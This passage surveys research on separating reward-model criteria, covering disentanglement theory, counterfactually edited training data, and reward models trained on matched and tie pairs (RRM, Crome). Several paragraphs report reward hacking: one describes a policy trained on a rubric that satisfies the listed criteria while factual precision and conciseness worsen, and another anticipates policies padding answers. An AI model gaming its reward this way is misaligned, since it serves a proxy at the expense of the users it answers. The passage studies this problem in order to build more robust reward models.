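Researchers who study images have worked on a closely related problem for years. They want a network to produce a "disentangled" description of each image, which is a list of numbers where each number corresponds to one underlying factor, such as an object's size or colour. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved that no method can guarantee a disentangled description from unlabelled, unpaired images without further assumptions about the model and the data.

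The simplest case has two independent factors, z₁ and z₂, each following a standard bell curve. Define two mixtures of them:

u = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and v = (z₁ − z₂)/√2.

The mixtures u and v are also independent, and each follows a standard bell curve. Any collection of images that z₁ and z₂ could have produced could equally have come from u and v, so no amount of such data can show which description is right. But changing z₁ alone changes both u and v. Locatello and colleagues show that infinitely many such mixtures exist whenever the factors are independent and have a probability density, even if they don't follow bell curves.

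The theorem doesn't rule out disentanglement in practice, since real images have structure that a suitable model might exploit. But the experiments in the same paper were discouraging. Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven datasets, and found that the random seed and training settings mattered more than the choice of method. They also found no reliable way to pick out the good models without labels.

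Reward models have labels, so the theorem doesn't apply to them directly. Still, u and v show how criteria can seem separable when they aren't. Two heads that computed u and v would have independent scores on the dataset, even though each responded to both criteria. A penalty on correlation, like the one in *ODIN*, could not detect the problem by itself.

Pairs can rule out the mixtures. *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Locatello, Poole and colleagues, 2020) trains on pairs of images that share some factors and differ in the rest. Suppose only z₁ changes between two images. A model based on z₁ and z₂ can explain the pair by changing one number, but a model based on u and v has to change both. Requiring the model to explain every pair with a single change therefore excludes u and v.

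Locatello and colleagues prove that every model that reproduces the distribution of pairs is disentangled, except that it may reorder the factors or rescale each one separately. The proof assumes that the factors are independent and continuous, that a smooth, reversible process produces the images, and that the learner has unlimited data. The learner must also know how many factors change in each pair, but not which ones. The shared factors must vary enough between pairs to distinguish every factor from the others. In experiments with more than 15,000 models on five datasets, the method worked reliably even when it had to estimate the number of changed factors.

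This method makes important use of the factors that didn't change. During training, the program treats the numbers that differ least between the two images as shared and makes the model use the same values for both. Training a citation head only on preferences has no equivalent step. In a matched pair, the citations differ and the length doesn't, but the Bradley–Terry loss for the citation head uses only the difference in citations. The matching length is useful for training a separate length head, which should give both answers the same score.

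### Consistency and restrictiveness

Shu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees*, divide disentanglement into two properties, consistency and restrictiveness, which different kinds of pair can guarantee. In a reward model, the citation criterion is consistent if its score stays fixed whenever citation quality does, even if length, relevance or anything else changes. It is restrictive if changing citation quality leaves the scores for all other criteria fixed. A criterion is disentangled if it is both consistent and restrictive.

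With just two criteria, and with r₁ and r₂ as their scores, the conditions for the first criterion are

consistency: the average of [r₁(s₁, s₂) − r₁(s₁, s₂′)]² is 0;

restrictiveness: the average of [r₂(s₁, s₂) − r₂(s₁′, s₂)]² is 0.

The primes mark a second value of the same attribute. For citations, consistency fails if length changes the citation score, and restrictiveness fails if citations change the length score. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) applies a requirement like consistency to a single overall reward. It separates the features that should determine the reward from those that shouldn't, such as length, and requires that the second group not affect the reward.

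Shu and colleagues compare several kinds of supervision, three of which have close counterparts in reward modelling.

| Kind of pair | How the two examples relate | Counterpart for a reward model | What it guarantees for that factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share pairing | They have the same value of one factor, and the others can differ | Tie pair | Consistency |
| Change pairing | They differ in one factor only | Matched pair | Restrictiveness |
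| Rank pairing | They are two random examples, with a label for which has more of one factor | Ordinary pair with an accurate label for one criterion | Consistency |

The guarantee for rank pairing means that random, unmatched pairs can prevent leakage, because in some of them the two attributes point in opposite directions. Suppose a head computes q + 0.3l. Random pairs will eventually include one in which one answer's citations are better by 0.1 and the other answer is longer by a full unit. The head scores the better-cited answer 0.2 lower and gets the pair wrong. Any leakage causes some mistakes like this, so a model that makes no mistakes has no leakage.

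Ordinary pairs with accurate labels can therefore provide information about leakage into the citation score that perfectly matched pairs cannot. In practice, the informative pairs may be rare and their labels may be wrong, particularly when the quality difference is small. A halo makes the labels worse by adding errors that favour the answer that is better overall.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar measured the effect of having few informative pairs. They used UltraFeedback, a public dataset with separate scores for each answer's truthfulness and instruction-following. They defined a reward that was one quarter truthfulness and three quarters instruction-following, used it to label pairs, and varied the correlation between the two criteria in the training data. They then tested each reward model on new pairs in which the criteria had either the same correlation as in training or a negative one.

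| Correlation in training | Accuracy with the same correlation | Accuracy with a negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

Accuracy on familiar pairs hardly fell, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the problem. Even the model trained on uncorrelated criteria did worse on the negatively correlated pairs, so the correlation doesn't explain all of the gap. But the gap more than doubled, from 4.8 points to 9.8, as the correlation rose. Across all of UltraFeedback, the correlation between these two criteria is 0.63. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar point out that unlimited data would solve the problem in principle, because the informative combinations do occur here, though rarely.

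None of the three kinds of pair guarantees both properties for the factor it concerns. For share and rank pairing, Shu and colleagues prove this with a counterexample that has three factors: an angle, and the two coordinates of a point that is equally likely to be anywhere on a disc. They compare the correct model with one that rotates the point by the angle. A disc looks the same after any rotation, so both models produce the same distribution of data and give the same value for the angle. But in the second model, changing the angle also moves the point. Similarly, better citations can change the relevance score even when the citation head is perfect.

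Shu and colleagues prove that if every factor has restrictiveness, then every factor is fully disentangled. This is because we can turn one answer into another with equal citation quality by changing the remaining criteria one at a time. If changing relevance, brevity or any other remaining criterion never affects the citation score, the two answers must have the same citation score, which is what consistency requires.

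### Training every head on every pair

This rule suggests a way to train reward models. A pair that changes one criterion should train that criterion's head with a preference and every other head with a tie. For a pair that changes criterion i, the loss becomes

−log σ(rᵢ(better) − rᵢ(worse)) + the sum over every other criterion j of T(rⱼ(better) − rⱼ(worse)),

where T(z) = −½ log σ(z) − ½ log σ(−z).

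T is the Bradley–Terry loss for a label that is equally likely to favour either answer. It is lowest, at about 0.69, when the scores are equal, and rises to about 0.81 when they differ by 1. The labels for three criteria are as follows.

| What the pair changes | Citation head | Relevance head | Brevity head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | Preference | Tie | Tie |
| Relevance | Tie | Preference | Tie |
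| Brevity | Tie | Tie | Preference |

If the developer has 1,000 matched pairs for each criterion, every head gets 1,000 preferences and 2,000 ties without anyone writing another answer. The preferences are still necessary, because a head that scored every answer zero would satisfy all the ties.

In the two-feature example, this method gives the citation head weights of (1, −0.75), as before, and the brevity head weights of (0, −1.25). Better citations no longer affect the brevity score, and each extra unit of length lowers it by exactly 1. The scores are perfectly separate, but the two sets of weights are not at right angles. Forcing the weights to be at right angles while holding the features fixed would bring some leakage back.

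The tie labels are correct only if the other criteria stayed the same. In the earlier example about bread, explaining four causes instead of two made the answer longer. Training the brevity head to treat those answers as equal would teach it to ignore some differences in length. Each head's label has to describe what actually changed in the finished pair, whatever the editor intended.

Pairs that change two criteria can still be useful. Suppose one set changes citations and length together, and another changes citations and tone together. Tone ties in the first set train the tone head to ignore citations, and length ties in the second train the length head to do the same. Together, the two sets give restrictiveness for citation quality, at least with respect to these two heads, although no pair changed citations alone. Shu and colleagues proved a general version of this result and tested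 it on six combinations of image datasets. Five behaved as the theory predicted, and they traced the exception to a training setting that kept the model from learning the data properly.

### Separation that the pairs do not guarantee

Developers may find that a reward model trained only on preferences from matched pairs has little leakage, which would not contradict the cancellation argument. Shu and colleagues trained 864 models on Shapes3D, a dataset of simple rendered shapes, using supervision aimed at either consistency or restrictiveness for particular factors. They then measured both properties for every factor in every model and found that the two were strongly correlated, even though neither implies the other.

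Shu and colleagues attribute this to inductive bias, the tendency of a network and its training method to favour some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. They don't know why the bias takes this form. They suggest that because of this bias, earlier researchers wrongly believed that labels or share pairs for a factor were enough to disentangle it. The correlation had exceptions. In a larger collection of models trained without supervision, one represented object colour with consistency but not restrictiveness, and another did the reverse.

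In the two-feature example, the angle between a₁ and a₂ and the starting weights act as the inductive bias. When the directions are at right angles and the weights start at zero, matched pairs seem to produce a separable score. The same pairs produce a leaking score if the developer switches to a base model in which the directions overlap. A separable score from one network is therefore weak evidence that the pairs caused the separation.

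### Where reward models depart from the theory

The theorems about images rest on conditions that reward models don't meet. One condition, distribution matching, requires the model to generate pairs with exactly the same distribution as the real ones. A reward model doesn't generate data and only has to order two answers correctly, which is a much weaker requirement than reproducing them. Adding ties to the loss imposes restrictiveness directly, but only on the training pairs and only as closely as training fits them. A policy may later write answers unlike any in those pairs.

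Shu and colleagues also assume that every factor can be recovered exactly from the output. An image of a ball is enough to determine the ball's colour. An answer's text is enough to determine its length, but not whether the survey it cites supports its claim. To judge that, the reward model needs access to the survey or prior knowledge of its findings. If the network's representation of two answers doesn't reflect a difference in accuracy, no head can score that difference, however well the pairs isolate it.

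Developers must also know what the factors are. The rule about restrictiveness requires suitable pairs for every factor, but developers can't list every attribute of a written answer. Shu and colleagues extend their theory to nuisance variables, which nobody labels or controls, such as the background of an image. Share pairs can handle these because everything except the shared factor is free to vary, including attributes that nobody has thought of. Change pairs hold the nuisance variables fixed, so even a complete set of them gives no evidence of how those variables affect the scores.

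The step-by-step argument also needs the intermediate answers to exist. If the only possible answers were short ones with two points and long ones with four, it would be impossible to move between them by changing length and completeness separately. Shu and colleagues therefore require the possible combinations of factors to be connected by steps that each change only some of the factors, and they give examples where the rules for combining properties fail without this condition.

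### Criteria that are correlated

Most early work on disentanglement assumed that the factors were independent, but quality criteria rarely are. Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020) studied what happens when this assumption is false in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*. In their example, a model that treats height and foot length as independent would generate many tall people with tiny feet, who hardly ever appear in the data. They prove that, under certain technical conditions, a model that assumes independent factors can match correlated data perfectly only by mixing the factors together, so fitting the data better can make the separation worse.

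They trained 4,260 models to test this. In images from Shapes3D, they correlated object size with viewing angle and measured how hard the two were to separate in the model's description. The entanglement score was 0.38 with the strongest correlation and 0.08 with none. The typical score for pairs of uncorrelated factors was about 0.09 in both cases.

Pairs of images that differed in one factor largely solved the problem and often produced perfect disentanglement, even though they never broke the correlation. When Träuble and colleagues changed an object's size, they chose a new size that was plausible for the viewing angle, so the change was usually small. This is encouraging for developers who can make only modest edits. However, they used the training method described earlier, which makes the model give unchanged factors the same values in both images. Their result therefore supports using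 matched pairs with ties on the other heads, but it doesn't show that preferences alone would be enough.

They also found a way to repair a model after training. Using labels for 100 images, they fitted a linear correction to the two mixed numbers, which reduced the entanglement score from 0.38 to 0.17. Using 10,000 labels reduced it only to 0.15. The correction failed in some other settings, such as when a factor, like colour, had no natural order.

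Later work replaces independence with a weaker condition. *Disentanglement of Correlated Factors via Hausdorff Factorized Support* (Roth, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2022) requires only that every combination of factor values is possible, even if rare. For example, cows usually stand on grass and camels on sand, but a cow can stand on sand. In experiments with more than 20,000 models, a training penalty based on this idea improved a standard disentanglement score by up to 61% over existing methods. *Interventional Causal Representation Learning* (2022) adds theoretical support with a proof that, in the paper's setting, dependent factors can be recovered, except for their order, offset and scale, if their values are bounded and each pair of factors can take every combination of values.

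Citations and brevity can meet this condition, because short, well-cited answers are uncommon but possible. Completeness and brevity can't meet it over their whole range, because a 20-word answer can't explain four causes in depth. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar use almost the same example for a pair of attributes whose effects are hard to separate, and note that separation becomes impossible if the attributes are perfectly correlated.

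*Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2026) addresses a more basic problem, which is that factors that depend on each other may have several equally good definitions. For example, a player's position on a field could be described by two distances along the sides or by an angle and a distance from the centre. The paper shows that local conditions on how the factors affect the data are not enough to choose between such descriptions, so the theory needs a further assumption about how the factors are distributed. Labels can also settle the choice, and reward models have this advantage because the developer decides what each criterion means.

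### Changes that affect more than one criterion

Editing one attribute can also cause another to change. Brehmer, Lippe and colleagues (2022) allow for this in *Weakly supervised causal representation learning*. Their examples include a row of standing stones, where pushing one over can knock down the next. They show that pairs of images from before and after a change are enough to recover the factors and the causal relationships between them, up to relabelling and rescaling. The data must include changes aimed at every factor individually, and each change must be a perfect intervention, which sets the factor's value regardless of what would normally determine it.

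Edits to an answer are unlikely to be so clean. When Llama 3 405B makes a comment more supportive, the new level of supportiveness still depends on what the original comment was about, and politeness tends to rise too. *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* (von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) divides the factors into a group that the edit leaves fixed and a group that it may change, and allows the two groups to depend on each other. Under suitable conditions, pairs are then enough to recover the fixed group as a whole, though not the separate factors within it. According to *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* (2023), this result covers only factors that the edit doesn't affect, directly or indirectly.

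In the two-feature example, suppose the longer answer in every tie pair also has better citations, by 0.1 units, but the label still marks the two answers as equal. The head must then satisfy 0.7w₁ + 0.8w₂ = 0. With w₁ = 1, this gives w₂ = −0.875, and each extra unit of length lowers the citation score by 0.1. This error is much smaller than the original leakage of 0.6, but more pairs of the same kind would not reduce it.

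The theory suggests that the pairs of supportiveness rewrites could separate supportiveness, politeness and empathy as a group from attributes that stayed fixed, such as the topic, but not from each other as long as all three changed together. To separate supportiveness from politeness, a developer would need other comparisons, such as one between a blunt comment that offers practical help and a polite one that offers none.

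## What happens to criteria the pairs never vary

Developers can make matched pairs only for the criteria on their list. Suppose the list contains citation quality, relevance and brevity, but readers also care about clarity. The developers never deliberately vary clarity, so the matched pairs provide no evidence that it matters. Researchers studying text classifiers ran into the same problem when they trained on edited examples.

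### Editing an example until its label changes

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid people to rewrite movie reviews. These editors had to reverse each review's sentiment, keep it coherent and change nothing unnecessarily. Adding the rewritten reviews to the originals gives counterfactually augmented data. The researchers hoped classifiers trained on it would learn which words cause a label and which merely occur alongside it. In the original reviews, "horror" predicts a negative label and "romantic" a positive one. Editors had no reason to change either word, so in the combined data both words appear with both labels and stop being predictive.

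A linear classifier trained on 1,700 original movie reviews labelled 80.0% of original test reviews correctly, but only 51.0% of edited ones, about as good as guessing. Training on both the originals and their edits raised these figures to 83.7% and 87.3%. The edits also helped BERT, a pretrained language model, with unfamiliar text. It labelled 85.1% of Amazon product reviews correctly after training on 3,400 original and edited movie reviews, compared with 80.0% after training on 3,400 originals.

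However, a single edit reveals only some of the words that matter. Kaushik and colleagues compared where two people edited each review and found that both changed only 25.5% of the places that either changed.

### Why partial edits can do harm

*An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) uses a linear model to explain why this matters. Each example has a label y, which is equally likely to be 1 or −1. Its robust features are normally distributed around yμᵣ and its spurious features around yμₛ. Only the robust features are guaranteed to have the same relationship with the label in testing as in training. Ordinary training data doesn't show which features are robust, so a model fitted by least squares uses both kinds.

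An ideal edit flips the label and shifts all the robust features by −2yμᵣ, which moves the example to where the opposite class is centred. The spurious features don't change, so the same values appear once with each label and no longer predict it. The model trained on the originals and edits gives the spurious features no weight, and its other weights are those of the best predictor that uses only robust features.

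If the editor changes only some of the robust features, the unchanged ones appear once with each label, just as spurious features do, so training gives them no weight either.

Proposition 1 in the paper compares partial edits with no edits. It measures error as the average squared difference between a model's output and the ideal predictor's, on test data where the spurious features are pure noise. All features have a variance of 1, and μᵣ and μₛ each have length 1. If μᵣ₁ is the part of μᵣ that belongs to the edited features, partial edits give a larger error than no edits when

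‖μᵣ₁‖² < (1 + √13)/6 ≈ 0.767.

Because ‖μᵣ‖² is 1, ‖μᵣ₁‖² is the edited features' share of the real signal. According to the proposition, edits that cover less than about three quarters of the signal are worse than no edits.

That threshold is too high because the proof treats the edited and unedited robust features as uncorrelated in the test data, although both depend on the label. Including the missing correlation term gives an error of (1 − a)/(2(1 + a)) for partial edits, where a = ‖μᵣ₁‖², compared with 1/6 for no edits. The threshold then falls to 0.5, so edits increase the error in this model if they cover less than half of the signal.

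For example, suppose two robust features, A and B, have means of 0.6 and 0.8 for positive examples, and one spurious feature has a mean of 1. A's share of the signal is 0.36 and B's is 0.64.

| Training data | Weight on A | Weight on B | Weight on the spurious feature | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.167 |
| Edits to A only | 0.44 | 0 | 0 | 0.235 |
| Edits to B only | 0 | 0.49 | 0 | 0.110 |
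| Edits to both | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |

The comparison also depends on how the spurious feature relates to the label after training. If it then predicted the wrong label as strongly as it had predicted the right one, the error without edits would rise to 0.389, and partial edits would be better than none whenever they covered more than an eighth of the signal. Narrow edits are therefore most useful when a developer expects a spurious correlation to reverse, as it might if a policy learned to pad its worst answers.

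### Experiments with edited sentences

Joshi and He tested this on SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. The first sentence, the premise, describes a scene, and a model must decide whether the second, the hypothesis, follows from it, contradicts it or does neither. Kaushik and colleagues had also collected edits of these pairs, which Joshi and He sorted by type. Joshi and He then trained RoBERTa, another pretrained language model, on 700 original examples and 700 edits of a single type, and compared it with RoBERTa trained on 1,400 unedited examples. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on tests built from each type of edit, averaged over five runs.

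| Training data | Replaced words | Inserted words | Replaced phrases | Changed quantities | Changed negation | Deleted words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | 75.16 | 74.94 | 76.77 | 74.36 | 69.25 | 65.76 |
| Replaced words | 79.70 | 68.61 | 71.46 | 69.90 | 66.00 | 61.76 |
| Inserted words | 67.83 | 79.30 | 70.53 | 66.31 | 55.00 | 69.75 |
| Replaced phrases | 77.14 | 76.43 | 75.31 | 71.26 | 66.75 | 70.16 |

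Training on insertions improved accuracy on insertions by about 4 points but reduced it on negation by 14. Training on replaced words improved accuracy on replaced words but reduced it on the other five types. Training on phrase replacements, the broadest category, reduced accuracy on other types the least. The drop on negation is the least certain of these figures, because that test had only 80 examples. The drop was 9 points when the researchers averaged over different samples of the training data.

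When Joshi and He added types of edits one at a time, keeping the training set at 1,400 examples, accuracy rose on MNLI, a dataset for the same task with other kinds of text. Collecting more examples with the existing mix of edits helped less. Edited data did better than unedited data only when there were fewer than about 2,000 examples.

The edits also strengthened two misleading patterns in the data. Hypotheses containing a word such as "no" or "not" were usually labeled "contradiction", and the edits made this more common. On a test that added an irrelevant negation to each hypothesis, models trained on the edited data scored 49.6%, compared with 57.5% for models trained on the unedited data. The edits also made "follows from the premise" a more common label when more than 90% of the hypothesis's words appeared in the premise. It is less clear whether this harmed the models, because those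 trained on either dataset scored below 10% on examples designed so that this shortcut fails.

In *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) had already found little benefit from the same collection of edits. RoBERTa did no better on MNLI after training on 8,300 original and edited examples than after training on 8,300 unedited ones. The model trained with the edits also did worse on the irrelevant-negation test than one trained on only the 1,700 originals from which the edits came. Minimal edits repeat most of the original wording, and the set with edits contained 42,500 distinct four-word sequences, compared with 60,200 in the unedited set.

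Edits can still be the better choice if they cost less. In *More Bang for Your Buck* (Khashabi, Khot and Sabharwal, 2020), people edited yes-or-no questions about a passage to change the answer. When an edit cost as much as a new question, the two were about equally useful for training. Edits were better value when they cost less than about 60% as much as new questions, and the researchers estimated that they actually cost about a third as much. A language model usually writes out the whole answer again when it edits one, so matched pairs are likely to save money mainly on labelling.

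### Larger edits and automated editors

Howard, Singer and colleagues argue in *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022) that minimal edits are often too simple and sometimes fail to change the label. In one example, a reviewer was sorry about having to rent a games console but can't wait to buy the game. An earlier automated method changed "unfortunately" to "fortunately", which left the review positive. Howard and colleagues' method kept the opening but had the reviewer say they couldn't recommend the game. It uses a version of GPT-2 trained on reviews with the target sentiment, and requires the new text to mention the main things the original mentioned.

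Classifiers trained with these looser rewrites did better on reviews from other domains than classifiers trained with either of two automated minimal-edit methods. They also did better than classifiers trained with human edits in most of those settings, but worse on test examples that people had edited. Howard and colleagues found that the rewrites still needed to stay fairly close to the originals.

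*CoBA* (2025) also moves away from minimal edits. It has a language model reduce a text to short statements of who did what, as a step towards new examples that counter several biases at once. In matched pairs, a freer rewrite can show more ways to cite well, but it is also more likely to change the answer's length or tone. Such changes matter less for sentiment.

Better language models haven't made edits reliable. *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* (2026) tested how well three models, the largest with 70 billion parameters, edit text in six languages. On English sentence pairs, their edits changed a classifier's prediction only 43% to 51% of the time. The models often just added "not", which frequently failed to produce the intended label. Training on the edits together with original data in all six languages raised accuracy on the English pairs by 1.2 to 2.4 points, but lowered it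 on the Swahili pairs by 1.3 to 3.8. When an edit doesn't produce the intended label, the reward model trains on a mislabeled pair.

### The right kind of independence

Developers can also discourage a model from using an attribute by adding a penalty to training, without making any edits. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, show that the right penalty depends on what caused the correlation. They call a predictor f counterfactually invariant to an attribute Z, such as length, if

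f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′,

where X(z) is the text as it would have been if Z had been z. A citation score with this property has no leakage from length.

Ordinary data contains only one version of each text, so nobody can check this condition directly. Veitch and colleagues derive independence properties that an invariant predictor must have in such data. If the label causes the text, as when a writer is asked for a well-cited answer, the score must be independent of length among answers with the same label. If the text causes the label, as when a reader rates a finished answer, and length and the label are correlated only through a common cause, the score must be independent of length across the whole dataset. A predictor can have the relevant property without being invariant.

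In their experiments, a penalty that enforced the wrong condition could make a predictor more sensitive to the attribute. The citation score in the first section is an example. It penalised padding because it was uncorrelated with length across all answers, when it should have been uncorrelated only among equally well-cited ones. Many preference datasets combine readers' ratings with answers that a model wrote or edited as instructed, so one penalty may not suit all the data.

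### Qualities missing from a reward model

Joshi and He's argument needs some changes before it applies to reward models. Their classifier is trained on originals and edits as separate examples, so an unedited feature appears with both labels and training reduces its weight to zero. When a reward model is trained on matched pairs, an unedited quality cancels out of the loss, so training doesn't directly change its weight.

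A quality that the matched pairs never vary can still lose weight when one overall score is trained on both matched and ordinary pairs. Suppose readers give citation quality and clarity a weight of 0.5 per unit each, and the better answer in every ordinary pair has one more unit of both. Readers choose that answer 73% of the time, so the two weights must add up to 1. Training on these pairs alone, with both weights starting at zero, gives each quality its correct weight of 0.5.

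The developer then adds matched pairs for citations. Readers would choose the better-cited answer in 62% of them, which corresponds to a weight of 0.5. But the labels come from the instruction to the editor, so they always favour that answer. If the developer trains the model to be 90% confident in these labels, the weight on citations becomes 2.2. The weights must still add up to 1, so clarity gets −1.2 and the model penalises clear writing. Ordinary pairs in which clarity and citations varied separately would limit this effect, as would labels that reflected how often readers prefer the better-cited answer.

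Separate heads avoid this competition, but they can leave clarity out of the reward. If the total reward is a weighted sum of scores for citations, relevance and brevity, and each score responds only to its own criterion, then improving clarity or any other unlisted quality can't change the reward. A citation head that also responded to other qualities might have rewarded clarity by accident, since people who write clearly may also cite well. Separating the criteria removes that benefit.

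Tie pairs can also train a model to ignore a real quality. Srivastava and colleagues start from a list of qualities that should matter, and they add tie pairs partly because editing a listed quality can accidentally change spurious attributes. If clarity is missing from the list and differs between the two answers in a tie pair, the tie label trains the model to ignore that difference.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) provides evidence that incomplete lists of criteria cause problems in practice. The researchers trained a policy on a rubric, or list of criteria. The trained policy beat the original model when strong language models scored answers against the rubric, but models of the same class preferred the original when they compared overall quality without the rubric. The paper describes how a policy can satisfy the listed criteria while factual precision,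 relevance and conciseness get worse. Scoring the rubric more accurately reduced the preference for the original model but didn't eliminate it.

Even when the pairs vary a criterion, they may leave part of it unvaried. Citation quality depends on both whether a source is reliable and whether it supports the claim. If every edit replaces a scientific survey with a travel blog, the head may learn to recognise reliable sources but not to detect whether they support the claim. It could then pass every test for leakage from length and still assign the top score when a claim about one lake cites a survey of another.

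### Adding ordinary data and more varied edits

Mixing edited examples with ordinary ones can prevent much of this harm. Joshi and He repeated their SNLI experiment with 7,000 examples, of which only 10% were edits. The model trained with insertions scored 77.25% on negation, the same as the model trained without edits. Its accuracy across all types of edit was slightly higher, at 72.91% compared with 71.41%. Joshi and He think the ordinary examples kept the model from relying too heavily on one type of edit.

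Mixing edited examples with ordinary ones didn't remove every loss. In a similar experiment on yes-or-no questions, 683 of the 9,427 training examples were edits and the rest were ordinary. Training on edits that replaced words improved accuracy on all five types of edit in the test, but training on edits that changed negation slightly reduced accuracy on two of them.

Román Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, found a similar benefit with edits from a newer language model. GPT-5 mini changed SNLI premises but not the hypotheses, and two model judges had to approve each edit. Román Jaimes then took a small classifier already trained on SNLI and trained it further on the original and edited examples, either alone or with an equal number of ordinary ones.

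| Further training | Accuracy on ordinary examples | Pairs with both the original and the edit correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.4% | 63.5% |
| Originals and edits | 84.1% | 81.0% |
| Originals and edits, plus ordinary examples | 88.4% | 81.0% |

Adding ordinary examples recovered most of the lost accuracy without reducing the gain on edited pairs. Román Jaimes attributes the loss to forgetting, but a change in the mix of labels may also have contributed. By design, "neither" was the right answer for only a sixth of the original and edited examples, compared with about a third of ordinary SNLI.

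These experiments trained classifiers on tasks with clear labels, so they support mixing as a strategy for reward models but don't show what proportion would work. Ordinary preference data can teach a reward model to reward clarity, but also to reward length again. Training the citation head on that data would bring back the leakage that matched pairs and ties were meant to remove. A developer could instead train a separate head for overall quality on ordinary preferences, and add tie pairs for known spurious attributes such as length. That head could reward clarity without anyone listing it as a criterion, but it could also reward spurious attributes that nobody had noticed.

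## Experiments with reward models trained on counterfactual pairs

Three research teams have trained reward models on answers that they edited or rearranged. Their pairs are counterfactual because each shows how a comparison would have turned out if one thing had been different. The earliest method changes the prompt and keeps the answers the same.

### Borrowing answers from other prompts

In *RRM*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) start from a weakness of ordinary preference data. Because both answers in a pair are about the prompt, a reward model can exploit a feature such as length without using the prompt. They use the term "context-free artifacts" for features like length and formatting that depend only on the answers.

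The RRM (robust reward model) method combines each prompt's two answers with the four answers to two other prompts chosen at random. These six answers make 15 possible pairs, one of which is the original. Eight pairs contain one of the prompt's own answers and an answer to another prompt, and the prompt's own answer is always labelled as better. The remaining six pairs contain only answers to other prompts and are labelled as ties.

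For example, a long bulleted answer about bread beats a single sentence about the Aral Sea when the prompt is about bread, but loses to it when the prompt is about the Aral Sea. Even the answer that people originally rejected for a prompt beats answers taken from other prompts. Length and bullet points therefore don't predict the winner in the new pairs.

Liu and colleagues trained a pairwise model, which reads the prompt and both answers and estimates the probability that the first is better. They added new pairs only if an ordinary reward model's probability was wrong by at least 0.2, which expanded the training data from 700,000 pairs to 2.4 million. On RewardBench, a benchmark of pairs with an agreed better answer, average accuracy rose from 80.61% to 84.15%. The largest gain was in the Chat-Hard category, from 51.54% to 65.57%. Many of the wrong answers in that category reply fluently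 to a slightly different instruction, so training on answers borrowed from other prompts helps the model reject them. Accuracy on reasoning fell from 94.58% to 90.62%.

They also planted an artifact by adding "Sure, here is the response:" to 10% of the winning answers in the training data. They then added the phrase to between 5% and 50% of a language model's answers and had each reward model choose the best of 8 or 64 answers. RRM chose answers with the phrase less often than the ordinary reward model did.

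Liu and colleagues argue that training on these pairs removes any direct effect of artifacts on the preference. However, a score can fit the new pairs and still reward length. Let m be 1 if an answer belongs to the prompt and 0 if it doesn't, and suppose the score is

r = m × (3 + q + 0.3l),

where q is quality and l is length, both at least zero. All borrowed answers score 0, so they tie. Answers that belong to the prompt score at least 3, so they beat borrowed ones. But between two answers that both belong, each extra unit of length still adds 0.3. To behave like this, a network has to distinguish relevant answers from irrelevant ones, which is what the new pairs train it to do. If RRM relies less on length in practice, that is because of how the network generalises from these pairs, and the loss doesn't guarantee it.

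The borrowed ties made little difference in Liu and colleagues' own tests. A policy trained on the reward model scored 8.31 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, when the ties were included and 8.44 when they were left out. The average length of its answers changed by one character.

### Upgrading and degrading one criterion

Srivastava and colleagues call their method Crome, for Causally Robust Reward Modeling. Gemini 2.0 Flash first lists five criteria that matter for a prompt. It then rewrites the worse answer to improve it on one criterion at a time, and rewrites the better answer to weaken it on one criterion at a time. Each rewrite and its original form a preference pair.

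When a user asked for a table of two causes of global warming, the criteria were accuracy, completeness, clarity, format and conciseness. The accuracy upgrade added an explanation of how greenhouse gases trap heat, which also made the answer longer and more complete. The conciseness upgrade made it shorter. Neither pair is perfectly matched, although some of the changes in length may cancel out across the five criteria.

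Crome's tie pairs work much like RRM's. Crome takes two answers to the same prompt and attaches them to an unrelated question, and they tie because neither answers it. In one case, two answers about the themes of a seventeenth-century comedy appear under a question about standards for connecting computer hardware.

The combined loss uses the tie loss T from the discussion of training every head on every pair:

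sum over preference pairs of −log σ(r(better) − r(worse)) + λ × sum over tie pairs of T(r(A₁) − r(A₂)).

The preference pairs include the original data as well as the edits, and λ is 1 in the experiments. (The printed equation has an extra minus sign before the tie term, which would push tied scores apart, but the surrounding text makes clear that the term should pull them together.) The loss gives every upgrade the same kind of label. In the global warming example, Gemini rated accuracy three times as important as conciseness, but the loss doesn't use that rating.

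Crome filters its new pairs with the same threshold of 0.2 as RRM. For ties, this keeps the pairs where an ordinary reward model strongly prefers one irrelevant answer to another, because those preferences are the most likely to come from an artifact. The final training set is about 3.5 times the size of the original set of 60,000 pairs.

The table gives RewardBench accuracy for pairwise and Bradley–Terry versions of three base models. The Bradley–Terry versions score each answer separately.

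| Base model and type | Ordinary, average | RRM, average | Crome, average | RRM, Chat-Hard | Crome, Chat-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, pairwise | 81.22 | 82.54 | 87.84 | 71.05 | 72.30 |
| Gemma-2-9B, Bradley–Terry | 79.14 | 83.46 | 85.46 | 69.15 | 65.83 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, pairwise | 78.18 | 82.04 | 83.15 | 64.80 | 61.73 |
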